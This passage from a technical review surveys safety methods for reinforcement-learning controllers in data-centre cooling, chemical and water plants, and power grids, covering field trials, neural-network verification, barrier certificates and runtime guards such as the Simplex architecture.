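where $a$ is the action in the log, $\pi(s)$ is what the new policy would do in the same state, and $w$ sets how much the estimated return counts. With fan speeds on a scale from 0 to 1 and a logged speed of 0.6, proposing 0.7 costs 0.01 and proposing 0.9 costs 0.09. Small departures are cheap and large ones need a large estimated gain. A bigger $w$ gives the policy more freedom, which in their experience saved somewhat more energy, up to a point.

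The second term does not include temperature, so it protects the plant only to the extent that the logged behaviour was safe. It also keeps the new controller close to the old one's behaviour, which is a drawback when the aim is to improve on it.

### Two server rooms in a working data centre

Zhan had already worked on offline learning for combustion in coal-fired power plants. The data-centre study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, took place in two rooms of a large commercial site in China that hosts a video-sharing service. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units supplied with cold water, and the learned controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. The controller learned from about 180,000 records covering 20 months in one room and 140,000 covering 15 months in the other. The researchers used no simulator.

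They first trained a graph neural network to model how the room's temperatures respond. It represents sensors and cooling units as points and links the ones that affect each other, so it doesn't have to learn that a fan at one end of the room has little effect on a sensor at the other. The model also predicts changes both forwards and backwards in time, and training penalises it when the two predictions disagree. This is perhaps best seen as a consistency check, since heat flow in a room is not reversible in any everyday sense, though the paper justifies it by the time symmetry of physical laws. Both the graph structure and this check reduced prediction errors in tests. The policy then learned from the model's internal representation of the room. The term left out of the objective above applies the same check to the policy's proposed actions.

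Temperature limits entered through the reward, as penalties of the form

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big)$$

where $T$ is a reading and $\rho$ its threshold. Three degrees below the threshold the penalty is about 0.05, at the threshold 0.69, and three degrees above it about 3.05. The controller therefore starts to pay before it breaks the limit. The team set each weight so that the different terms had similar sizes in the logs. In a small test room, multiplying the temperature weight by 5 and by 10 made little difference to energy use, and the room stayed within its limit each time. The choice of weight was evidently less delicate here than the general warnings suggest.

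The data centre's operator let the controller run four cooling units per room at first, then six, then all of them. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID control, two daytime periods in May | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| Learned control of four units, daytime periods in May | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
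| Learned control of six units, six days in September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Learned control of all units, autumn | 3.40 (24 hours) | 4.85 (55 hours) |

The savings of 14 to 21 percent apply to the cooling units inside the rooms and leave out the chillers that supply the cold water. In Room B, the units' power use fell from about 37 to 30 kilowatts while the servers drew around 600. The controller ran the fans more slowly and opened the valves slightly wider. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a 10 percent cut in speed saves 27 percent of the power. Using more cold water could have shifted some of the electricity use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked the water pumps' speed and the temperature of the incoming water and found little change, which is reassuring, though chiller electricity would have been a more direct measure.

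The 21 percent figure comes from comparing one November day with a few hours in May, a weaker comparison than the one in the Trane trials, where the two controllers alternated daily. In a longer test in Room B, the learned controller ran for two weeks and the conventional one for the next two, and the learned controller used less cooling energy at every level of server load. I trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

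The team observed no cold-aisle temperature above the 25 °C threshold during the 2,000 hours. Engineers had screened the candidate policies on logged data before using any of them, and in the early stages PID controllers still ran most of the units. The software also averaged each command with the previous four, so after a sudden change in load only a fifth of the policy's response reached the equipment at first. The result therefore reflects these measures as well as the learned policy, and it covers less than three months. A company that employs four of the researchers funded part of the work.

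The small test room, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, allowed riskier comparisons. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, under a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two other learned controllers saved energy but let the cold aisle overheat, while Zhan's stayed within the limit. One of the two that overheated used conservative Q-learning, an offline method that assigns lower values to unfamiliar actions, but this caution did not prevent the overheating.

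### Rejecting uncertain actions

Zhan's policy had learned to avoid high temperatures in general, but training did not give it a step that checks a particular command against a particular limit. Luo and colleagues built their cooling controller around such a step. For every candidate action, the ten networks that predicted energy use also predicted the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, the software kept the action only if

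$$\mu+\alpha\,\sigma\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, or spread, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The team used $\alpha = 1$.

If the limit is 45 °F, the networks' mean prediction is 44.2 °F and $\alpha = 1$, a spread of 0.5 °F gives a sum of 44.7 °F, and the action passes. With the same mean prediction and a spread of 1.0 °F, the sum is 45.2 °F, and the software rejects the action. With $\alpha = 2$, the first action would also fail, because its sum would rise to 45.2 °F.

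The ten networks have the same layout, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more where the data are thin, so the spread between them is a rough measure of how far an action lies from the training data. The software also applies the filter before it makes its occasional exploratory choices, so any action it picks because the energy savings are uncertain has already passed the pessimistic test on temperatures and flows.

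One standard deviation is a modest margin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that spread, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six. Disagreement between the networks can also understate their error, because all ten learn from the same data and can share a mistake. For instance, the early networks that took no account of the setpoints could have made very similar predictions and still been useless for judging a setpoint. Even with the filter, the controller broke some limits in the trials.

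### Using physics to predict overheating

A neural network trained on data with no overheating is unlikely to predict overheating well. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a network on random actions, including ones that overheated the hall, and it predicted hall temperature to within 0.5 °C on average. The same kind of network did badly when trained only on the records of a safe conventional controller, so learning safety from data alone required data from the unsafe conditions that everyone was trying to avoid.

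Their alternative was to start from an equation for the heat balance of the hall. In its simplest form, once temperatures have settled,

$$T=T_{\text{in}}+k\,\frac{P}{f}$$

where $T$ is the hall temperature, $T_{\text{in}}$ the temperature of the supply air, $P$ the servers' power, $f$ the airflow and $k$ a constant. Safe records are enough to estimate $k$, and the equation then extends to conditions outside them. If supply air at 18 °C warms by 8 degrees on its way through, the hall is at 26 °C. Halve the airflow and the air warms by 16 degrees, which puts the hall at 34 °C and over the limit. A fuller version, which follows the temperature as it changes, had an average error below 0.9 °C with only safe records to learn from.

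The complete method began by training the controller to imitate the conventional one. This alone reduced violations and cut the time needed to reach good performance from about 400 simulated days to about 50. The controller then learned by acting, while software used the heat equation to check each command and made the smallest change that would keep the predicted temperature within its limit. Compared with reward penalties, the method cut violations by 94.5 to 99 percent. It also used 18 to 26.6 percent less total power than conventional control.

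All of these results come from simulation. EnergyPlus calculates the temperature of a well-mixed hall from the same kind of heat balance that the controller used to check its commands, so the controller's physics was bound to fit. Real halls have hot spots, which Wang and colleagues partly addressed with a second, more detailed simulation of airflow around 299 servers, where the method saved 14 percent against PID control. Even if the 94.5 percent cut is accurate, it leaves 55 of every thousand violations. Simulation did allow them to count the violations that penalties cause, an experiment that Zhan and colleagues could not have run in a room of servers belonging to other people.

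### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Chemical plants have used automatic control for decades, but people still do some jobs themselves. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not managed to do. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, on how a learned controller took over the task. The automation company Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored the coverage.

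The controller first learned in a simulator that the team built from plant data. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if its actions were hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, it only made recommendations, which operators checked and entered by hand. When it began to move the valves itself, rule-based limits restricted its commands, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on.

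The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say they have since grown comfortable with the AI and learned from some of its moves. It keeps the level within about 5 percent of the target, and they would like to narrow that to 2 percent.

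Yokogawa (2023) announced that the controller had been formally adopted after almost a year of testing, and that it used 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. The figure doesn't cover the plant's total steam use. Yokogawa also said that the same model could stay in use after maintenance work had modified the plant, but later reported that a refined model started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but the claim of robustness would be stronger if it were clear which model stayed in use after which change.

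By 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, far longer than any of the cooling trials. According to Sakura, it had no model-related problems in that time. Its task is also much smaller than in those trials, as it only moves two valves to hold a level. ENEOS chose the task partly because it had a clear objective and useful data.

### Water treatment in Alberta

The Canadian company RL Core instead lets its controllers learn on the plant itself. It ran an early pilot in Drayton Valley, Alberta, a town of about 8,000 people. According to *ISL Adapt*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the pilot sent all its treated water to the sewer, so water from a bad experiment could not reach anyone's tap.

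By June 2025, the town's treatment plant was using learned control. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that the software continually adjusts the dose of cleaning chemicals and how often the filters are washed, within ranges that the operators set. Revan MacQueen, an engineer at RL Core, explains in Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025) that before a controller goes live, the company and the operators agree on hard limits for quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds.

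A range on the dose is an action constraint, but the quality of the treated water also depends on the incoming river water, which changes with sewage, wildfires and the weather. Operators who rely on the range alone must therefore choose one in which every dose is acceptable for any river conditions. A range that narrow may leave little room for savings, which is a good reason to keep somebody watching the plant. MacQueen expects operators to remain necessary.

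Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports that the pilot project cut chemical use by 13 percent and the water wasted in washing filters by 15 percent. It does not give the length of the test or the baseline, so these figures carry less weight than those from the cooling trials. Alberta Enterprise (2025), an investor's account, lists several water facilities that use the software, including Edmonton's wastewater plant, where it is meant to reduce odours and chemical costs. In a June 2026 company release on Business Wire, RL Core describes its product as a constrained form of reinforcement learning that needs no simulator. Frank Mannarino, a senior vice president at the utility EPCOR, says in the release that the work contributed directly to savings at its wastewater plant, but he does not quantify them.

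## Proving safety before the controller is used

Training can make violations rare, but the evidence for this comes from situations that somebody simulated or logged. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a region, including those nobody has tried. People call a learned controller "verified" to mean either that the network's outputs stay in range for all inputs in some region, or that the network and the plant together stay safe over time. Software has become good at checking output ranges, which depend only on a fixed formula. Safety over time is much harder to prove because it also depends on how the plant responds.

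### Bounding a network's outputs

The simplest way to check an output range is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with its lowest and highest possible values. Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between 0 and 1:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)\qquad\quad y=3-h$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since $2x_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and subtracting $x_2$ lowers it by at most 1, the quantity in brackets lies between −1 and 2. ReLU raises the lower end to 0, so $h$ lies between 0 and 2, and the output $y$ lies between 1 and 3 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

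These bounds are exact, but bounds computed the same way for deeper networks are usually too wide. Suppose a later layer computes $h-2x_1$. Both terms lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −2 and 2, while the true range is −1 to 0. The difference could reach 2 only if $h=2$, which requires $x_1=1$, and $2x_1=0$, which requires $x_1=0$. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, even though both depend on $x_1$. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and usually widens them again, until the bounds are still correct but too wide to be useful.

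Verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, tighten the bounds by writing them as formulas in the inputs. Here, $h$ is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}(2x_1-x_2+1)$ and at least $2x_1-x_2$. Subtracting $2x_1$ from both cancels much of the dependence on $x_1$, and the range shrinks to between −1 and ⅔. Verifiers can then split the problem into cases. When $2x_1-x_2$ is positive, $h-2x_1$ equals $-x_2$. When it is negative, $h$ is 0 and the result is $-2x_1$, with $2x_1$ smaller than $x_2$. Both cases give a range of −1 to 0, which is exact. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion. Verifiers therefore split only where the looser bounds can't determine whether the property holds.

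Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen such tools performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses both techniques. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. One long-standing set of problems uses aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems in the set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

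Another benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid's generators to meet a given demand. The verifier checks whether a prediction could break the limits on power balance, line flows, generator output or voltage by more than a set tolerance. The largest network has 680,000 parameters, close to the size of each of the ten networks in the Trane cooling controller. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, and in 62 it proved that the limits hold within the tolerance. Size alone is therefore probably no longer a reason to leave such networks unverified. But each problem covers only variations around a known pattern of demand, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that these variations don't exactly match physical laws.

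Verifiers also have bugs. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that separate software can check.

A fixed action constraint needs no such proof, because software can enforce it directly. Output proofs are more useful for conditional rules. For example, a manager might require that the fans run at 70 percent or more whenever the hall is above 30 °C, or that cooling never decrease as the hall gets hotter.

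### The network and the plant together

To check whether running the fans at 70 percent keeps the hall below 32 °C, a verifier needs a plant model, a set of equations for how the plant responds to commands. The contest that Ladner and colleagues ran tests networks on their own. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition for the closed-loop problem, in which the controller and plant are analyzed together. Only four tools took part in it in 2026.

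Reachability analysis computes every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that none of them is unsafe. Suppose a server hall is between 24 and 26 °C. The servers warm it by 1 to 2 degrees per step, and the controller cools it by $1+(T-24)/2$ degrees, where $T$ is the current temperature, so the cooling in the first step is also between 1 and 2 degrees. Combining the extremes of these three ranges puts the next temperature between 23 and 27 °C. Repeating the calculation puts the one after that between 21.5 and 28.5 °C, and the range keeps growing.

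The growth is an error of the same kind as in the tiny network, because the calculation pairs the hottest hall with the weakest cooling. A better tool keeps the link between temperature and cooling. The next temperature is then

$$T_{\text{next}}=\frac{T}{2}+11+w$$

where $w$ is the warming, between 1 and 2 degrees. Starting from 24 to 26 °C, this gives 24 to 26 °C again, so the hall can never leave that range. Real systems rarely work out so neatly. When the range doesn't close on itself, the proof covers only as many steps as the tool can compute before its bounds become too loose.

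With a safety certificate, there is no need to follow the system step by step. One kind, the Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If the warming in the example is always 1.5 degrees, the hall settles at 25 °C, and $(T-25)^2$ is a Lyapunov function. Starting at 27 °C, the temperature falls to 26 and then 25.5, and the function falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25.

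A barrier function shows that a system stays out of unsafe states, whether or not it settles. Call it $h$ again, though it is now a function of the plant's state $x$ and has nothing to do with the neuron above. It must be negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every state where the system may start. At every state where $h$ is at least zero, it must also satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

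Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, the factor $1-\gamma$ is never negative. If $h$ is at least zero now, the right-hand side is at least zero, and so is $h$ at the next step. The same argument then applies to the step after that. After $k$ steps,

$$h(x_k)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)^k\,h(x_0)\ \ge\ 0$$

so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. Suppose $h$ is 32 minus the hall temperature, and the hall is at 28 °C, so $h$ is 4. With $\gamma=0.25$, $h$ may fall by at most a quarter at each step, so the hall may warm to 29 °C, then 29.75 °C, then about 30.3 °C. With $\gamma=1$, the hall may reach 32 °C in one step.

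The distance to the limit rarely works as a barrier function. If the chilled water supply has just failed, a hall at 31.9 °C will pass 32 °C whatever the controller does, so $h$ must already be negative in that state. Most of the work is finding a function that excludes every such state without excluding so many others that the plant can't do its job.

Researchers increasingly train a second neural network to be the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a learner proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier looks for a state where the certificate's conditions fail. Any such state goes into the training data, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no such state or time runs out.

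The verified examples are still small. The competition's safety-certificate problems involve systems with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all twelve problems, and half of the certificates were faulty. A set of 80 Lyapunov problems about a drone moving in two dimensions used a network with 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80, and no other tool proved any.

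These networks are much smaller than the image classifiers in the same contest because a certificate has to hold over the whole operating region, while an image problem covers only small changes to one picture. Checking ten values of each of six state variables means checking a million combinations, and each additional variable multiplies that by ten. Verifiers are much more efficient than checking every point on a grid, but Jin lists scaling to large power systems as an unsolved problem.

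### Voltage controllers that are stable by construction

For some plants, designers can avoid the search for a certificate by restricting the network so that every version of it is stable. Voltage control on local grids is a good candidate. The inverters that connect solar panels can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, and lower it by absorbing some. Let $e_i$ be the amount by which the voltage at inverter $i$ exceeds its target, and let $f_i(e_i)$ be the rate at which that inverter's own small network reduces its reactive power. In the standard simplified model of a local grid, while demand and sunshine stay constant,

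$$\frac{de}{dt}=-X f(e)$$

The matrix $X$ describes how reactive power at each point affects the voltage at every other. It is symmetric and positive definite, which means roughly that extra reactive power pushes voltages up overall. Now take $V=\tfrac12 e^{\top}X^{-1}e$, which is zero when every voltage is on target and positive otherwise. Substituting the equation above gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\sum_i e_i\,f_i(e_i)$$

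So $V$ is a Lyapunov function as long as each $f_i$ has the same sign as its voltage error, meaning that each inverter must cut its reactive power when its voltage is too high and increase it when the voltage is too low. This condition does not depend on the matrix, so the argument holds for any grid of this type, whatever the exact properties of its cables.

A network can satisfy the sign rule automatically. If all the weights that multiply its inputs are zero or positive, its output $g(e)$ cannot fall as its input rises. Subtracting $g(0)$ and adding a small positive multiple of $e$ gives a function that passes through zero and always increases. Training can then change how strongly the inverter responds at each voltage, but not the direction of its response.

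The proof needs more conditions on real equipment. Inverters adjust in steps, and a correction that is too strong overshoots. Suppose one unit of reactive power moves the voltage by 2 volts. An inverter that corrects by 0.4 units per volt turns an error of 4 volts into 0.8 volts at the next step. At 1.2 units per volt, the error becomes 5.6 volts in the opposite direction and keeps growing. Designers must therefore also cap the slope of $f_i$, which requires some knowledge of $X$ after all. An inverter also has limited capacity and can't follow the rule once it reaches its maximum.

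Not every method with "barrier" in its name provides a proof. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, trained a controller to disconnect some demand after a short circuit so that voltages recover in time. They worked on a simulated grid with 39 connection points. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward. In the first third of a second after the fault clears, the penalty is proportional to

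$$\sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i-0.7)^2}$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at point $i$ as a fraction of its normal value. The penalty grows without limit as a voltage nears 0.7, and Vu and colleagues argue that a controller with a finite reward will therefore almost surely never cross that limit.

The argument has a gap, because simulated voltages move in jumps. The penalty is 400 at voltages of both 0.75 and 0.65, on either side of the limit, so a voltage that jumps past the limit may be penalized no more than one that stops just short. The method did work in tests. After one simulated fault, voltages recovered in time at all four monitored points, while an ordinary learned controller failed at three of them. But the evidence from these tests doesn't extend to faults that nobody simulated.

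### Checking a certificate while the plant runs

Much of the effort in a full proof goes into states that the plant will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, and only around the states that the system could reach soon. At each time step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach from its current state within a set time. The monitor needs a plant model and the range of possible commands, but not the policy itself, so it would work even if a supplier kept the controller secret.

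If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe state for the boundary where the certificate equals zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear within each piece. The monitor can therefore test the certificate's conditions on one piece by solving a few linear inequalities, then move to the neighbouring pieces inside the region. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning, and the system can switch to a baseline controller.

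The guarantee holds only if the monitor finishes each check before the next reading arrives and looks ahead by the time the fallback needs plus two reading intervals.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. They compared it with a conventional tool that tries to verify the whole certificate beforehand. They ran 323 simulated approaches from random starting points for each certificate.

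| Certificate network | Full check beforehand | Warnings, looking 4 seconds ahead | Warnings, looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Safe, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Safe, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Faulty, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found faults in the third certificate that the full check had not found in two hours. The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds available on the satellite. That would be easily fast enough for a chiller plant with an equally simple model, but too slow for the inner loops of a power converter.

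A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go but might never reach. With the longest horizon, the monitor would have interrupted more than half of the approaches that used the largest certificate. A short horizon causes few interruptions but leaves less time to react. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may act too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified region, and that checks near the boundary take longer. The monitor also doesn't prove safety in advance, because an operator learns that the certificate is faulty only once the plant is running, though this is acceptable for a plant with a good fallback.

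### The case for demanding proofs

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for an electricity grid. The dangerous situations that tests miss are often combinations of events, such as a transformer overheating in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Patching the problems that tests do find often creates new ones. For example, a rule against shutting down a power station when demand is high could block a necessary emergency shutdown. Tests also show how a system behaved under certain conditions, but don't quantify how it will behave in general.

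The argument is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. Dalrymple points to nuclear power, where standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Showing this by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30,000 plant-years without a failure. No learned controller will have such a record before someone has to decide whether to use it. Simulations can cover that many years of operation, but only under the conditions their designers included.

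Dalrymple proposes instead that domain experts, with help from AI, turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI system then has to produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets these requirements, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the controller. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

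This was the plan behind Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed at the time. One of its projects, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, aims to give learned controllers safety guarantees so that they can coordinate large numbers of small devices at the edges of the power grid. According to the project's description, grid operators have not adopted these methods because they lack such guarantees. That is plausible for grids, though operators of cooling plants and motorways have adopted learned controllers without a safety proof.

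The programme has since moved away from physical systems. ARIA's (2024) original call offered £5.4 million for ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped the second funding call for applications that control physical systems and now puts cybersecurity first. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA says it made the change because general AI models improved faster than it had expected, which made secure software more urgent, so the decision is not evidence that proofs for grids had failed. But the programme ends in late 2027 and now looks unlikely to produce a proven grid controller in everyday use by then.

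The programme's new director, Ammann, is also more cautious about what proofs can do. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". Ammann prefers learned certificates, where AI does the computationally demanding search and a small trusted program checks the result. The competition results suggest that this is a sensible direction, but that it has a long way to go from six state variables to a national grid.

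### Proofs about an imperfect model

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover only the plant model and the written specification. When a pump wears, a technician replaces a valve, or a cooling tower clogs, the equations no longer describe the plant. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that verified properties of a network give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings. In the verification contest's Lyapunov problems, the designers made the drone easier to verify by replacing its equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which put the proof further from the physical machine.

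Supporters of proofs don't dispute this. Dalrymple says that the guarantee holds only while conditions match the mathematical model, and Ammann expects that people will mainly be trusting the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit carefully. A proof can't correct an incomplete specification. For example, the cars that blocked the on-ramp would have passed a proof that they never collide.

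Model error is easier to deal with, because engineers can put a bound on it and include the bound in the proof. Suppose the real next state never differs from the predicted one by more than $\varepsilon$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference. Then it is enough to prove that

$$h(\hat{x}_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)+L\varepsilon$$

where $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the predicted state. The error can reduce $h$ by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the original barrier condition still holds for the real plant. The voltage controllers above are more fortunate still, since their continuous-time proof holds whatever the exact values in the grid model.

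A larger error bound makes the controller more cautious. If predictions for the hall with a 32 °C limit and $\gamma=0.25$ can be wrong by 0.9 °C, then at 28 °C the controller may choose only actions with a predicted temperature of 28.1 °C or less, whereas a perfect model would allow 29 °C. At 31.5 °C, it must find an action predicted to cool the hall by almost 0.8 °C in one step. If the equipment can't do that, there is no proof for that state and the permitted range has to shrink, until with a large enough error no useful range remains.

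The bound also needs evidence. The 0.9 °C in this example is the average error of the heat equation that Wang and colleagues fitted to safe records, but the proof needs the worst-case error. Engineers can calculate some worst cases from physics, such as the most heat that a hall full of servers can produce. They estimate others from past records, which seldom include the conditions that matter most. A stuck valve could cause an error larger than any bound small enough to be useful.

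Both Dalrymple and Ammann therefore want software to keep comparing the running plant with the model. In the example, a single reading more than 0.9 °C away from its prediction would show that the proof no longer applies. The comparison takes little computation and is worth making even for a controller that has no proof, because a gap would also reveal a worn pump or a clogged tower.

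## Runtime guards that override unsafe actions

A runtime guard is separate software that checks each command a learned controller proposes, and blocks, corrects or replaces unsafe ones before they reach the equipment. Most plants that adopt a learned controller already have a baseline controller that has run them acceptably for years, and the guard can fall back on it. Nobody has to verify the neural network if the check is sound and a safe alternative action is available.

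### A trusted controller in reserve

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller (which may be a learned policy), a high-assurance controller to fall back on, and a decision module that switches between them. In a chiller plant, these could be the neural networks, the hand-written Sequence of Operations, and a small program that chooses between them every five minutes.

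The guard has to switch to the baseline before a reading reaches its limit. Suppose a server hall must stay at or below 32 °C. The baseline runs the fans at full speed, but they take two minutes to reach it, and the hall may warm by up to 1 °C per minute during that time. A handover at 31.5 °C could let the hall reach 33.5 °C, so the baseline has to take over at 30 °C or below.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy every limit, which here means temperatures up to 32 °C. Recoverable states are a subset of these, and once the plant is in that subset, the baseline can keep it there. With the fans at ordinary speed, the recoverable states are temperatures up to 30 °C.

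The switching test follows from these definitions. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, and let $F(x,a)$ contain every state the plant might reach during the next step if it is in state $x$ and receives command $a$, for any weather and load within assumed bounds. The guard accepts the command only if

$$F(x,a)\subseteq R$$

Suppose the plant starts in $R$. If the guard accepts the command, the next state is in $R$ because the command passed the test. If the guard rejects it, the baseline acts instead, and the next state is in $R$ by the definition of recoverable. The same holds at every later step, and since $R$ contains only admissible states, the plant never breaks a limit, however the policy chooses $a$.

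Suppose the learned controller proposes a fan speed that would warm the hall by 0.2 to 0.8 °C over the next minute. At 29 °C the guard accepts it, because the hall would reach at most 29.8 °C. At 29.5 °C the guard rejects it, because the hall could reach 30.3 °C, although that is still well below the limit.

A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change that could happen in one step, and switch to the baseline whenever the plant leaves the smaller set. If no command could warm the hall by more than 1.5 °C a minute, the baseline takes over above 28.5 °C. This is easy to compute because the guard doesn't have to predict the effect of each command, but it blocks harmless commands between 28.5 and 30 °C.

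With this design, engineers have to verify the baseline controller and the decision module instead of the network. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash in their operating system can leave the plant unprotected. Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify this backup controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some heavily verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while others don't assume the backup is safe. Without that assumption, the guard must also check the backup's commands.

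The fallback in the Trane cooling trials would not meet the stricter standard, since it broke some of the written limits itself. Returning control to it gave operators familiar behaviour, which is useful in an emergency, but did not guarantee that the plant would stay within those limits.

### Masks, shields and filters

Switching to the baseline throws away the whole command, even when a small change would have made it safe. Several other guards intervene more selectively. An action mask removes forbidden options before the policy chooses, which suits a controller with a short list of options and a rule that software can check exactly. A shield lets the policy choose, tests the choice and substitutes a permitted action if the test fails. A predictive filter uses a plant model to look several steps ahead, and makes the smallest change to the command that leaves a safe way to continue. (Usage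 is loose, and some authors call all of these shields.)

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes guards that check a whole sequence of upcoming commands while the system runs. If the check doesn't finish in time, the guards use a stored safe sequence.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a correction so simple that it takes three lines of code. They assume that over one step, a reading such as temperature responds to the command in a straight line:

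$$c_{\text{next}}\approx c+g\cdot a$$

Here $c$ is the present reading, $a$ is the list of commands, and $g$ lists how much the reading changes for one unit of each command. A small neural network estimates $g$ from the current state. If the policy proposes $\mu$ and the limit is $C$, the safety layer looks for the nearest command that respects the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g\cdot a\le C$$

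The solution is

$$\lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{c+g\cdot\mu-C}{g\cdot g}\Big),\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda g$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed command would exceed the limit. The smallest correction that removes this excess is along $g$. Subtracting $\lambda g$ from the command lowers the predicted reading by $\lambda\,(g\cdot g)$, so dividing the excess by $g\cdot g$ gives a correction that is just large enough. If the proposed command is already safe, $\lambda$ is zero and the command goes through unchanged.

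Suppose a room is at 25 °C, its limit is 27 °C, and the policy outputs a fan-speed reduction of 15 percentage points. If each point of reduction warms the room by 0.2 °C, the room would reach 28 °C, which is 1 °C over the limit. Then $\lambda=1/0.04=25$, and the corrected reduction is $15-25\times0.2=10$ points, which brings the room to 27 °C.

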